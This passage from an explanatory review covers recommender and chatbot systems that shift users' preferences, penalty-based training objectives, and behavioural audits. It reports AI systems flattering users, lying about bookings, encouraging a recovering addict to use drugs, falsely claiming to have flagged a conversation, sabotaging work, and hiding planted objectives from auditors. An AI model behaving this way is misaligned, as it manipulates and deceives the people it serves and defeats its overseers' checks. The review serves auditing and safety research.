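where x_t is the item the user chose at step t. It compares how much the user values these items with how much they would have valued the same items if their preferences had developed safely. The distance is large when a system gets people to love things they would otherwise have disliked.

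A penalty can then discourage such shifts. Let r be the value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences, r₀ their value under the initial preferences, and r_rand their value under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. Subtracting a third of each distance gives

$$r-\tfrac13(r-r_0)-\tfrac13(r-r_{\text{rand}})=\tfrac13\,(r+r_0+r_{\text{rand}})$$

so the recommender has to please three versions of the same person equally.

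### What the penalty achieved in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Preferences are directions on a circle, and users whose preferences fall in two regions choose more consistently, which makes them easier to please. The long-horizon recommender pushed nearly all users' preferences to one spot. The myopic recommender had a weaker effect in the same direction, while random recommendations left preferences more spread out and drifting the other way.

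| Recommender | Value under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-recommendation preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender's total is 35% lower than the myopic one's, and the myopic one's is 40% lower than the penalised long-horizon recommender's. The 40% gap is partly built in, because only the penalised recommenders were trained on the total used as the score. The effect of the horizon is more informative. Looking far ahead gave the worst total when the reward was engagement alone and the best when the reward included the penalty.

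The penalty also reduces engagement. The paper describes the loss as slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49. The penalised long-horizon recommender also chose items that users would have liked better with their original preferences (6.21) than they did with their actual ones. The researchers say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed, but this result suggests a slight tendency in that direction.

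These figures come from training and scoring with the simulation's true preferences. With a model learned from logs instead, the long-horizon recommender with the penalty still scored higher than the one without it. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total, at 7.17 against a true 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised one was close (15.15 against 15.52). A company relying on such a model would therefore have underestimated the problem in the unpenalised recommender, where it was worse.

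### What the method takes for granted

The forecasts depend on the choice model being roughly right. Poor predictions of held-out choices can reveal a bad model, but different motives can lead to the same choice. In Brown's example, someone stops scrolling at a video for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, hated it, thought it a waste of time, or looked up because their spouse was talking.

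The distance also flags harmless changes. It counts a user's new love of jazz against a music service just as it would count a grudge the service had created. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a consequence of being cautious. But the formula uses only the items the user chose, so the distance may not register that a system has changed someone's politics if it is now showing them cookery videos.

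Random recommendations also influence users. Suppose half the items available to the two-item recommender are provoking. A random recommender would show at least three of them in about 95% of ten-turn conversations, so nearly all users in the "safe" baseline would end up hooked. At the end of the conversation, the measure would show little difference between this baseline and a system that had hooked its users on purpose.

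*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests another baseline. It draws on psychological models in which people drift back to an underlying opinion when they consume less of what a recommender offers. If these models are right, designers could estimate the baseline from people who take a break. But by this standard, any lasting change would count as unnatural, including House's.

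### When the judge changes too

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues ask a more basic question: if a person's preferences change, which of them should the system serve? To the usual process of states, actions and rewards, they add the person's *cognitive state* θ, meaning whatever affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, with probabilities

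$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, including steps when the person was in a different cognitive state. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under all the reward functions.

For example, suppose a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Bob initially rates a step at 10 if he is left alone and at −100 if he is shown conspiracy theories. After one exposure, he believes them and rates being shown them at 100. He remains a believer as long as the system keeps showing them to him. The totals over ten steps are as follows.

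| Whose judgement counts | Always show conspiracies | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

A recommender that collects clicks uses the first row and would convert Bob in any conversation of three or more steps. By Bob's initial judgement, it should never convert him.

Bob's rating of −100 may be too mild if he dreads becoming a believer. To prevent the conversion over ten steps, he would have to rate the first exposure below −800. But the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply, and the ratings alone can't settle which Bob should prevail. Adding up ratings from different times assumes that they share a scale, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute this assumption.

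### Eight candidate objectives

The 2024 paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Allows influence that pays immediately |
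| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can prevent a genuine change of mind |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop further |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Someone has to choose it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
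| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could arise | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time, final and myopic rewards all let the system change the user who judges it. The final reward allows this most freely, because in Bob's case even a single step is enough to make conversion the best choice. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles how chatbots are usually trained on human ratings. People rate a reply after reading it, so a reply can earn a high rating by flattering them or hiding information.

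Fixing the judge in advance causes another problem. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training starts, the initial reward favours keeping him a believer and drawing him back if he begins to recover. Asking him again every few months wouldn't help much, since he would ask for more conspiracies each time.

A reward based on one fixed set of preferences can even favour changing the person into someone who disagrees with those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a user called Derek wants above all to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him, he becomes one and finds that he hates it. His initial preferences still favour keeping him writing, however miserable he is. The natural-shifts reward also favours this, because without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

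ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, tries to avoid choosing between versions of the person. A policy π is acceptable only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every } \theta$$

where EU_θ is the expected total according to cognitive state θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the system must pick one that it couldn't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version welcomes. But doing nothing always passes the test, and when the versions disagree strongly it may be the only policy that does.

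The paper's most damaging example for all such formulas concerns Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her ratings and the way they change are identical to Bob's, so a formula that uses only these has to treat both alike. Yet many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would say that it should nudge Diana. ParetoUD leaves both alone, so the trainer never nudges anyone to exercise.

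Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description would separate the two cases, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant. Their formalism also has no direct way for a person to rate the change itself, for example by saying "I don't mind coming to like conspiracies, but I mind being talked into it". They suggest adding such *meta-preferences*. This seems to me the most useful next step, because people are bothered mostly by how Bob came to want what he wants.

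### Withholding credit for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) avoid ranking preferences. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, such as a person's political opinions. The system keeps its long horizon but gets no credit for reward it gains through the delicate part.

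To do this, they calculate the return as if the delicate variable Z had developed the way it would have under some default action ā. The system then chooses the action a that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

where U is the return. In the two-item example, Z would be the number of provoking videos the user has seen, and the default would be to show useful items. For a new user, Z stays at zero in the calculation. Every provoking item is then worth 0.1 clicks however long the conversation lasts, and the system has no reason to show any. It can still learn to ask about subtitles, because that question earns its later reward by informing the system, without changing what the user wants. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, protecting the user's partisanship would similarly remove the benefit of showing posts from the opposing side.

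An agent trained with the path-specific objective doesn't try to keep the delicate variable constant. In the researchers' example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way earns 10 but has a person standing in it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way, but it takes the short way if the person has already fallen in for some other reason.

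The researchers think this flexibility is often desirable, but less so for a recommender. If a user arrives already hooked on provoking videos, the calculation starts from that state, so the system will show more of them. Myopic training has the same weakness.

### What counts as natural change?

The path-specific objective also needs a baseline, and the paper offers three. Designers can simulate how the variable would develop under a policy they trust, use a rule for how it usually develops, or hold it at its current value. Simulating it is the most principled option but requires a good simulation of the user. Holding it constant is simple but assumes that people would hardly change on their own.

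Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested all three approaches in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where selecting the most accurate recommenders had sped up the drift in users' interests. They changed the score used for selection to treat interests as delicate and loyalty to the platform as acceptable to influence. Each approach slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended.

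But the drift didn't stop. Even a random recommender changed people's interests, and an accurate one changed them faster. Removing the incentive protects people only if the system's side effects are harmless, a condition the researchers call *stability*. It fails if, say, the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise them. A recommender rewarded only for interesting the user will then radicalise them as a side effect.

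The calculation also depends on how often someone would click if they had watched the provoking videos but their interests had developed as though they hadn't. No real person is in that position, so beyond a single step even a randomised experiment can't measure this. Designers have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. They also need some way to observe opinions, and someone has to decide which parts of a person are delicate. Protecting political views but not musical taste, for example, is a moral judgement that has to be made before the method is applied.

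### Initial wishes, later endorsement or consent

The case for judging influence by people's initial wishes is strongest when they ask to be protected from their own later choices. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. Brown cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently don't want their moment-to-moment choices to always prevail. But these people set their own limits for a particular purpose, which is very different from letting a system hold someone to every preference they had when they signed up.

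A reward based on whether users later endorse an influence can allow for education, therapy and acquired tastes, whose value people may be unable to see beforehand. But users whom the system has converted to new views can also endorse what happened to them. Users' later answers can also differ from their earlier ones for reasons other than the system's influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that methods that learn from people's choices are poor at working out how or why those people's moral preferences changed.

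Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose combining several tests. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice, and that influence on preferences is neither avoidable nor bad in itself. Their system would try to improve the person's well-being within limits:

- the person at the end must not reject what happened
- preferences must not move too far or too fast from a baseline
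- factual errors that shape the person's preferences must not grow
- short-term wants must not come into lasting conflict with deeper values.

When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should also keep their options open.

The limit on factual error is the most interesting because it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. It uses information that the ratings leave out, namely that the conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs while the nudges to exercise don't give Diana any. A limit on how far preferences move can't distinguish the two cases, since both people's preferences move equally far, and both people endorse the result. But the provoking videos might also satisfy the limit on factual error, because someone can come to care too much about a quarrel without believing anything false.

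Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch without an experiment and do not specify how large each limit should be. They also admit that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system works badly when that development is harmful, as with addiction. Someone has to decide that an addict's preferences are a poor baseline, which brings back the choice ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

Requiring consent would let users decide which influence is acceptable. Brown argues that clicks can't show which desires people want to have, so recommenders should ask them and give them control over what they see. He also argues that recommenders should explain their choices, because people draw conclusions about themselves from what they are shown. In one of his examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she is behaving like one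 and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But she may have been shown the content because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

Consent seems to me the most promising of the three standards for a recommender, because asking is easy and the answer can cover the change itself. But the answer may depend on whether the system asks before or after it has influenced the user. If the two-item recommender asks a new user whether they would like to spend their evenings on a quarrel about a television series, they will probably say no, but after the third video they will probably say yes. A system rewarded for obtaining consent would learn to ask when users are most likely to agree.

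## What can an audit of behaviour detect, and what does it miss?

A behavioural audit checks a finished system's outputs and their effects on people, whereas the remedies so far change how a system learns. Auditors don't have to settle first whose preferences should count. They can report that a recommender draws new users into quarrels and leave others to decide whether that is acceptable. The problems they can detect depend on whether they look at single replies, whole conversations, pairs of similar users or what happens to people later.

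### Single replies

The simplest audit gives a chatbot a fixed set of prompts and scores each reply. Williams and colleagues ran three tests of this kind on the chatbots they had trained on simulated users' ratings. In the first, the chatbot answers quiz questions with and without a hint about what the user thinks the answer is, and the test measures how much the hint changes its accuracy. In the second, the chatbot comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of maths, and the test checks whether the comments get kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the third, the chatbot completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each, and the test checks the results for toxic language.

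Chatbots that had learned to encourage theft or lie about bookings mostly scored about the same on these tests as the original model. When only 2% of the users in training had rewarded bad advice, there was no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the scores, but the chatbot still encouraged users' harmful urges. A company that relied on the scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

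The benchmarks probably missed the harmful habits because they gave the chatbots little occasion to misbehave. For example, a chatbot answering a quiz question has no chance to encourage a gambler. It is less likely that the habits appeared only in the conversations the researchers had trained on, because they carried over to new topics and sometimes to quite different tasks. The chatbot that had learned to steer people towards risky choices also lied about failed bookings, which had played no part in its training.

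Williams and colleagues also considered using a language model as the auditor. The judge that had filtered their training data could catch overt harm, but it would again miss much of the subtler steering. This kind of check also needs conversations like those in training, which usually only the company has, because other prompts may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Single replies can reveal tricks that fit into one step, such as flattery or a lie, but they reveal much less about a strategy whose steps each look acceptable. In the two-item example, a reviewer who sees only the second provoking video would take it for a poor guess, and one who sees only the eighth would call it good personalisation. The reviewer needs to see the whole sequence, because a system that only follows people's tastes would drop a kind of video that the user keeps ignoring, whereas this one keeps showing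 it until the user starts to click.

### Whole conversations

An auditor who reads the conversation from the beginning can see that pattern. Many chatbot failures also appear late in a conversation. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over five replies, a judge model quotes the sentence that most clearly shows each failure. 6% of the quoted sentences come from the first reply, compared with 31% from the fifth. A test that stops after one reply would detect 1% of the most severe failures.

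The judge quotes the clearest sentence, which isn't always the earliest, so some of these conversations may have started to go wrong sooner. Late failures also don't show that a chatbot has learned to plan ahead, because it may gradually become more agreeable as the conversation goes on.

*Who's in Charge?* gives an example of how individually harmless favours can add up. The study used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In one group of conversations, users asked for help with romantic messages. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, Claude gave them the exact wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. These users sent the texts with little or no change and came straight back for the next instruction. Elsewhere in the data, some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

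Counting messages can also expose a problem that no single message shows. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former product safety lead at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, the chatbot had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released in earlier research with MIT. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

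These classifiers already existed, so a lack of tools was not the obstacle. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes running a similar check during the conversation. A language model reads the conversation so far, then checks each new message for signs of a one-sided emotional bond. The work is so far a small feasibility study.

Complaints are another source of evidence, and they come from the people most likely to have been harmed. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

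### How many conversations are enough?

Auditors who can't read everything have to take a sample. If a share p of all conversations shows the harmful behaviour, the chance that n random conversations include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the auditor needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. The table applies this to the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target. It also uses real figures from Anthropic, which puts severe cases in the 1.5 million Claude conversations at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject. Those cases have the potential to distort what users believe, value or do, and need not come from deliberate targeting.

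| Where the harm occurs | Share of all conversations | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation with 2% of users | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| A tenth of conversations with 2% of users | 1 in 500 | 1,497 |
| Severe cases, Anthropic's highest rate | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Severe cases, Anthropic's lowest rate | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The first two rows assume that the targeted users chat as often as everyone else. All four rows give only the chance that the sample contains a case, which a reviewer still has to recognise. Suppose a judge model catches half of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A sample of 1,497 would contain about three harmful conversations, and the judge would flag one or two of them along with about 15 harmless ones. The chance of catching at least one would be 78%, compared with 95% if the judge caught every one.

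Averaging an audit's scores can hide bad behaviour that the audit caught in individual conversations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, then ran the company's automated auditor on these and two versions without that training. On its own, the auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had scored the other two correctly in nearly every conversation that showed sabotage, but their averages over thousands of conversations were no worse than those of the harmless versions. A researcher who read the worst-scoring conversations classified all five versions correctly within two hours.

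Harm aimed at a small group would also be hard to see in an average score. If harmful conversations score 9 on a scale of harm and all others score 2, harm in 2% of conversations raises the average from 2 to only 2.14.

Auditors can find rare cases better by sampling the people most at risk. If they know who belongs to the targeted 2%, and a tenth of those people's conversations show the harm, they need 29 conversations from that group instead of 1,497 from everyone. Companies can sometimes identify such people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample would need nearly 2,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one from the larger group.

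Outsiders have no such list, and they can't easily check the company's count. Georgetown Law (2025) criticises OpenAI for not explaining its method in detail and for warning that later figures may not be comparable. Without comparable figures, outsiders can't tell whether a new model has made things better or worse.

### Matched users

Auditors can test for selective harm by comparing how the system treats pairs of users who are identical except for one trait. They hold the same conversation with both users and repeat it enough times to rule out chance.

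Williams and colleagues tested the chatbot on the case of a restaurant owner who is addicted to methamphetamine and has been clean for three days. When his profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a "small hit" to get through the week. When the profile gave him traits typical of independent users, the chatbot behaved normally. When the researchers asked it directly whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no, so an audit based on its stated principles would have found nothing wrong.

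Choosing which user trait to vary is hard. In one version of the experiment, the chatbot learned to exploit people who liked red. An auditor could have compared users by age, income and gullibility without finding any difference in how the chatbot treated them. The company could search its training data for traits that go with high ratings for bad replies, but outsiders would have to guess which traits to test.

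A model's own output can sometimes show an auditor what to test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted a behaviour in several models that made them praise the work of Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models rarely discovered this. The study then gave the auditor a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts on one model and 15 of 16 on another.

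Outsiders can audit a recommender by creating fake accounts that follow the same script except in one respect, such as whether they watch the first provoking video. The audit shows how the recommendations diverge afterwards. But a fake account has no tastes or opinions to change, so the audit can't show how the recommendations affect a person.

### Changing the training instead of the user

Comparing matched users shows that a system treats people differently, but it doesn't identify the cause. To test whether a long horizon is the cause, auditors can train copies of the system with the same reward, data and starting point but different discount factors, then compare their choices in the same situations. In the two-item example, a copy trained with a discount factor of 0.5 would show a new user useful items, while one trained with 0.9 would show provoking ones.

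An auditor still has to examine how the copies' behaviour differs, because the copy with the longer horizon may only have learned to ask better questions. Copies can also differ by chance, so each setting needs several training runs. If the copies behave alike, the training may have been too weak to find long strategies, as Williams and colleagues suspected of their own ten-turn experiments.

Another test distinguishes a system that asks good questions from one that changes what the user wants. Auditors run the trained system in a simulation where nothing it shows can alter the user's tastes, and measure how much reward it loses. In the two-item example, the provoking policy gets 6.6 clicks over ten turns from users whose tastes it can change. If the click rate for provoking items stays at 0.1 however many the user has seen, the same policy gets 1.0. The useful policy gets 5.0 in both cases.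 A question about subtitles would also keep its value, because the answer still helps the system choose its next suggestion.

A more flexible system might respond to the lack of clicks by switching to useful items, which would hide some of the loss. Auditors can avoid this by training a second copy of the system on the unchangeable users and comparing its first few choices with the original's. Kasirzadeh and Evans could have done this with their news recommender. Either way, the ordinary simulation has to include realistic changes in taste, which UNICORN's does not.

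### Later effects on people

Records of conversations show what a system did, but seldom what became of the user. To protect privacy, *Who's in Charge?* looked at each conversation by itself, so it mostly measured the potential for harm. It also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations where users left feedback. This may be because the models changed, because different people left feedback, or because their trust in the chatbot changed.

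The randomised trial that could show whether a recommender polarises people would also work for other effects. A company would keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older system, or one trained on shorter-term outcomes, for several months and compare their tastes, opinions and well-being with those of other users. This can reveal slow changes that aren't visible in any single conversation, such as a growing interest in quarrels or less contact with friends.

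An audit that compares group averages can miss harm to a minority of users. If a system shifts some attitude by one standard deviation in 2% of users and doesn't affect the rest, the group average moves by only 0.02 standard deviations. A study would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. If the system shifted everyone by 0.2 standard deviations, fewer than 400 per group would be enough. A trial with a few thousand people could therefore find no effect even though the system had changed some of them a great deal. Comparing how many people in each group changed a lot would help.

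These stronger tests need quite different kinds of access.

| Test | What it isolates | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Paired users | The effect of one trait on how the system behaves | Conversations with the system, and control over any profile or memory it uses |
| Different horizons | The effect of counting later rewards | The training code, reward and data, and the money to train several copies |
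| Users who cannot change | How much reward comes from changing people | A copy of the system and a simulation of its users |
| Held-out groups | Effects on people's tastes, opinions and lives | Control over which system people get, and their agreement to repeated surveys |

Outsiders can often run the first test alone. The studies of Twitter by Milli and colleagues and of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues are the closest so far to independent audits of a recommender's effects on real people. The Facebook and Instagram study depended on the company changing what people saw in their feeds.

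### How a sycophantic update passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Its replies flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

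In the company's checks before release, the update generally scored well on standard sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

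The trial with users had a weakness that neither account mentions. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the things it measures in such trials, and the update had added those ratings to the reward. A model that has learned to please the people who rate it will do well in both training and the trial, whether or not it helps them, so an audit needs at least one measure that the training didn't use.

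OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the trial with users looks good.

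OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions with and without the new ratings signal, so it isn't clear how much the signal contributed. The company said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help if people tire of flattery or come to regret acting on it, but if flattery keeps them satisfied for months, the longer measure will reward it too.

### Looking for an objective nobody has named

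OpenAI's testers might have caught the problem if someone had told them what to look for. To test how well auditors do without such a hint, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, giving a model a hidden objective related to reward hacking and training it not to reveal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective.

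Skilled teams are scarce, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the exercise. Anthropic's researchers therefore built AI agents to do the same job, which they describe in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this exercise while developing the agent, so its success rate may be lower on new exercises. Success depended heavily on tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data, which outside auditors usually lack.

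*AuditBench* tests 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The AI auditor can make up to ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

But the results depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it were the easiest to audit. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, the auditor identified the behaviour in only 22.2% of attempts, and no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. A behaviour that develops because it earns clicks isn't learned from documents describing it either. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn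 that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. On the other hand, a recommender trained on clicks has not been trained to conceal its behaviour.

Some patterns of behaviour build up over a conversation. In one simple planted example, the model becomes more and more excitable as the chat goes on. The auditor received summaries of test conversations that explicitly described the rising enthusiasm, but it fitted this evidence to a familiar problem and concluded that the model was sycophantic.

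Asking a system about its own behaviour is a poor substitute for investigating it. Before the training against confessing, Sheshadri and colleagues' models confessed on about 51% of test prompts if they had learned from documents, but on only about 9% if they had learned from conversations. The stronger version of the training cut both rates to 2% or less. Confessions can become less reliable even without training to conceal anything. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom games, the prosecutors got worse at recognising invented evidence as training went on.

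### From a finding to a repair

An audit doesn't fix anything by itself. Developers can respond to a bad result by withholding the system, or they can turn the result into a new reward or penalty and retrain it. Wei and colleagues' penalties for misconduct and those that Dynalize writes during training are examples of the second approach.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods significantly reduced the problem and largely preserved the model's general abilities. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other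 tasks.

Developers learn less from a test once they use it in training. If a judge recognises 70% of harmful conversations, and training against its verdicts removes all of those and no others, the harm falls by 70% but the audit then finds none. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the judge can't recognise any of the remaining cases. The system may also replace the behaviour it lost with more of the harm that the judge misses, as the booking assistant did when it stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips.

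Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and using them only to decide whether to release the system. Those tests should differ in kind from the ones used in training, since tests of the same kind could miss the same problems.

Even tests kept for the release decision lose some of their value with repeated use. If each harmful version of a system has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a company that trains five such versions and releases any that passes has a 41% chance of releasing at least one. The company is selecting for systems that pass, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments selected for learners with high scores. A version that passes after four others have failed needs a new test before anyone relies on the result.
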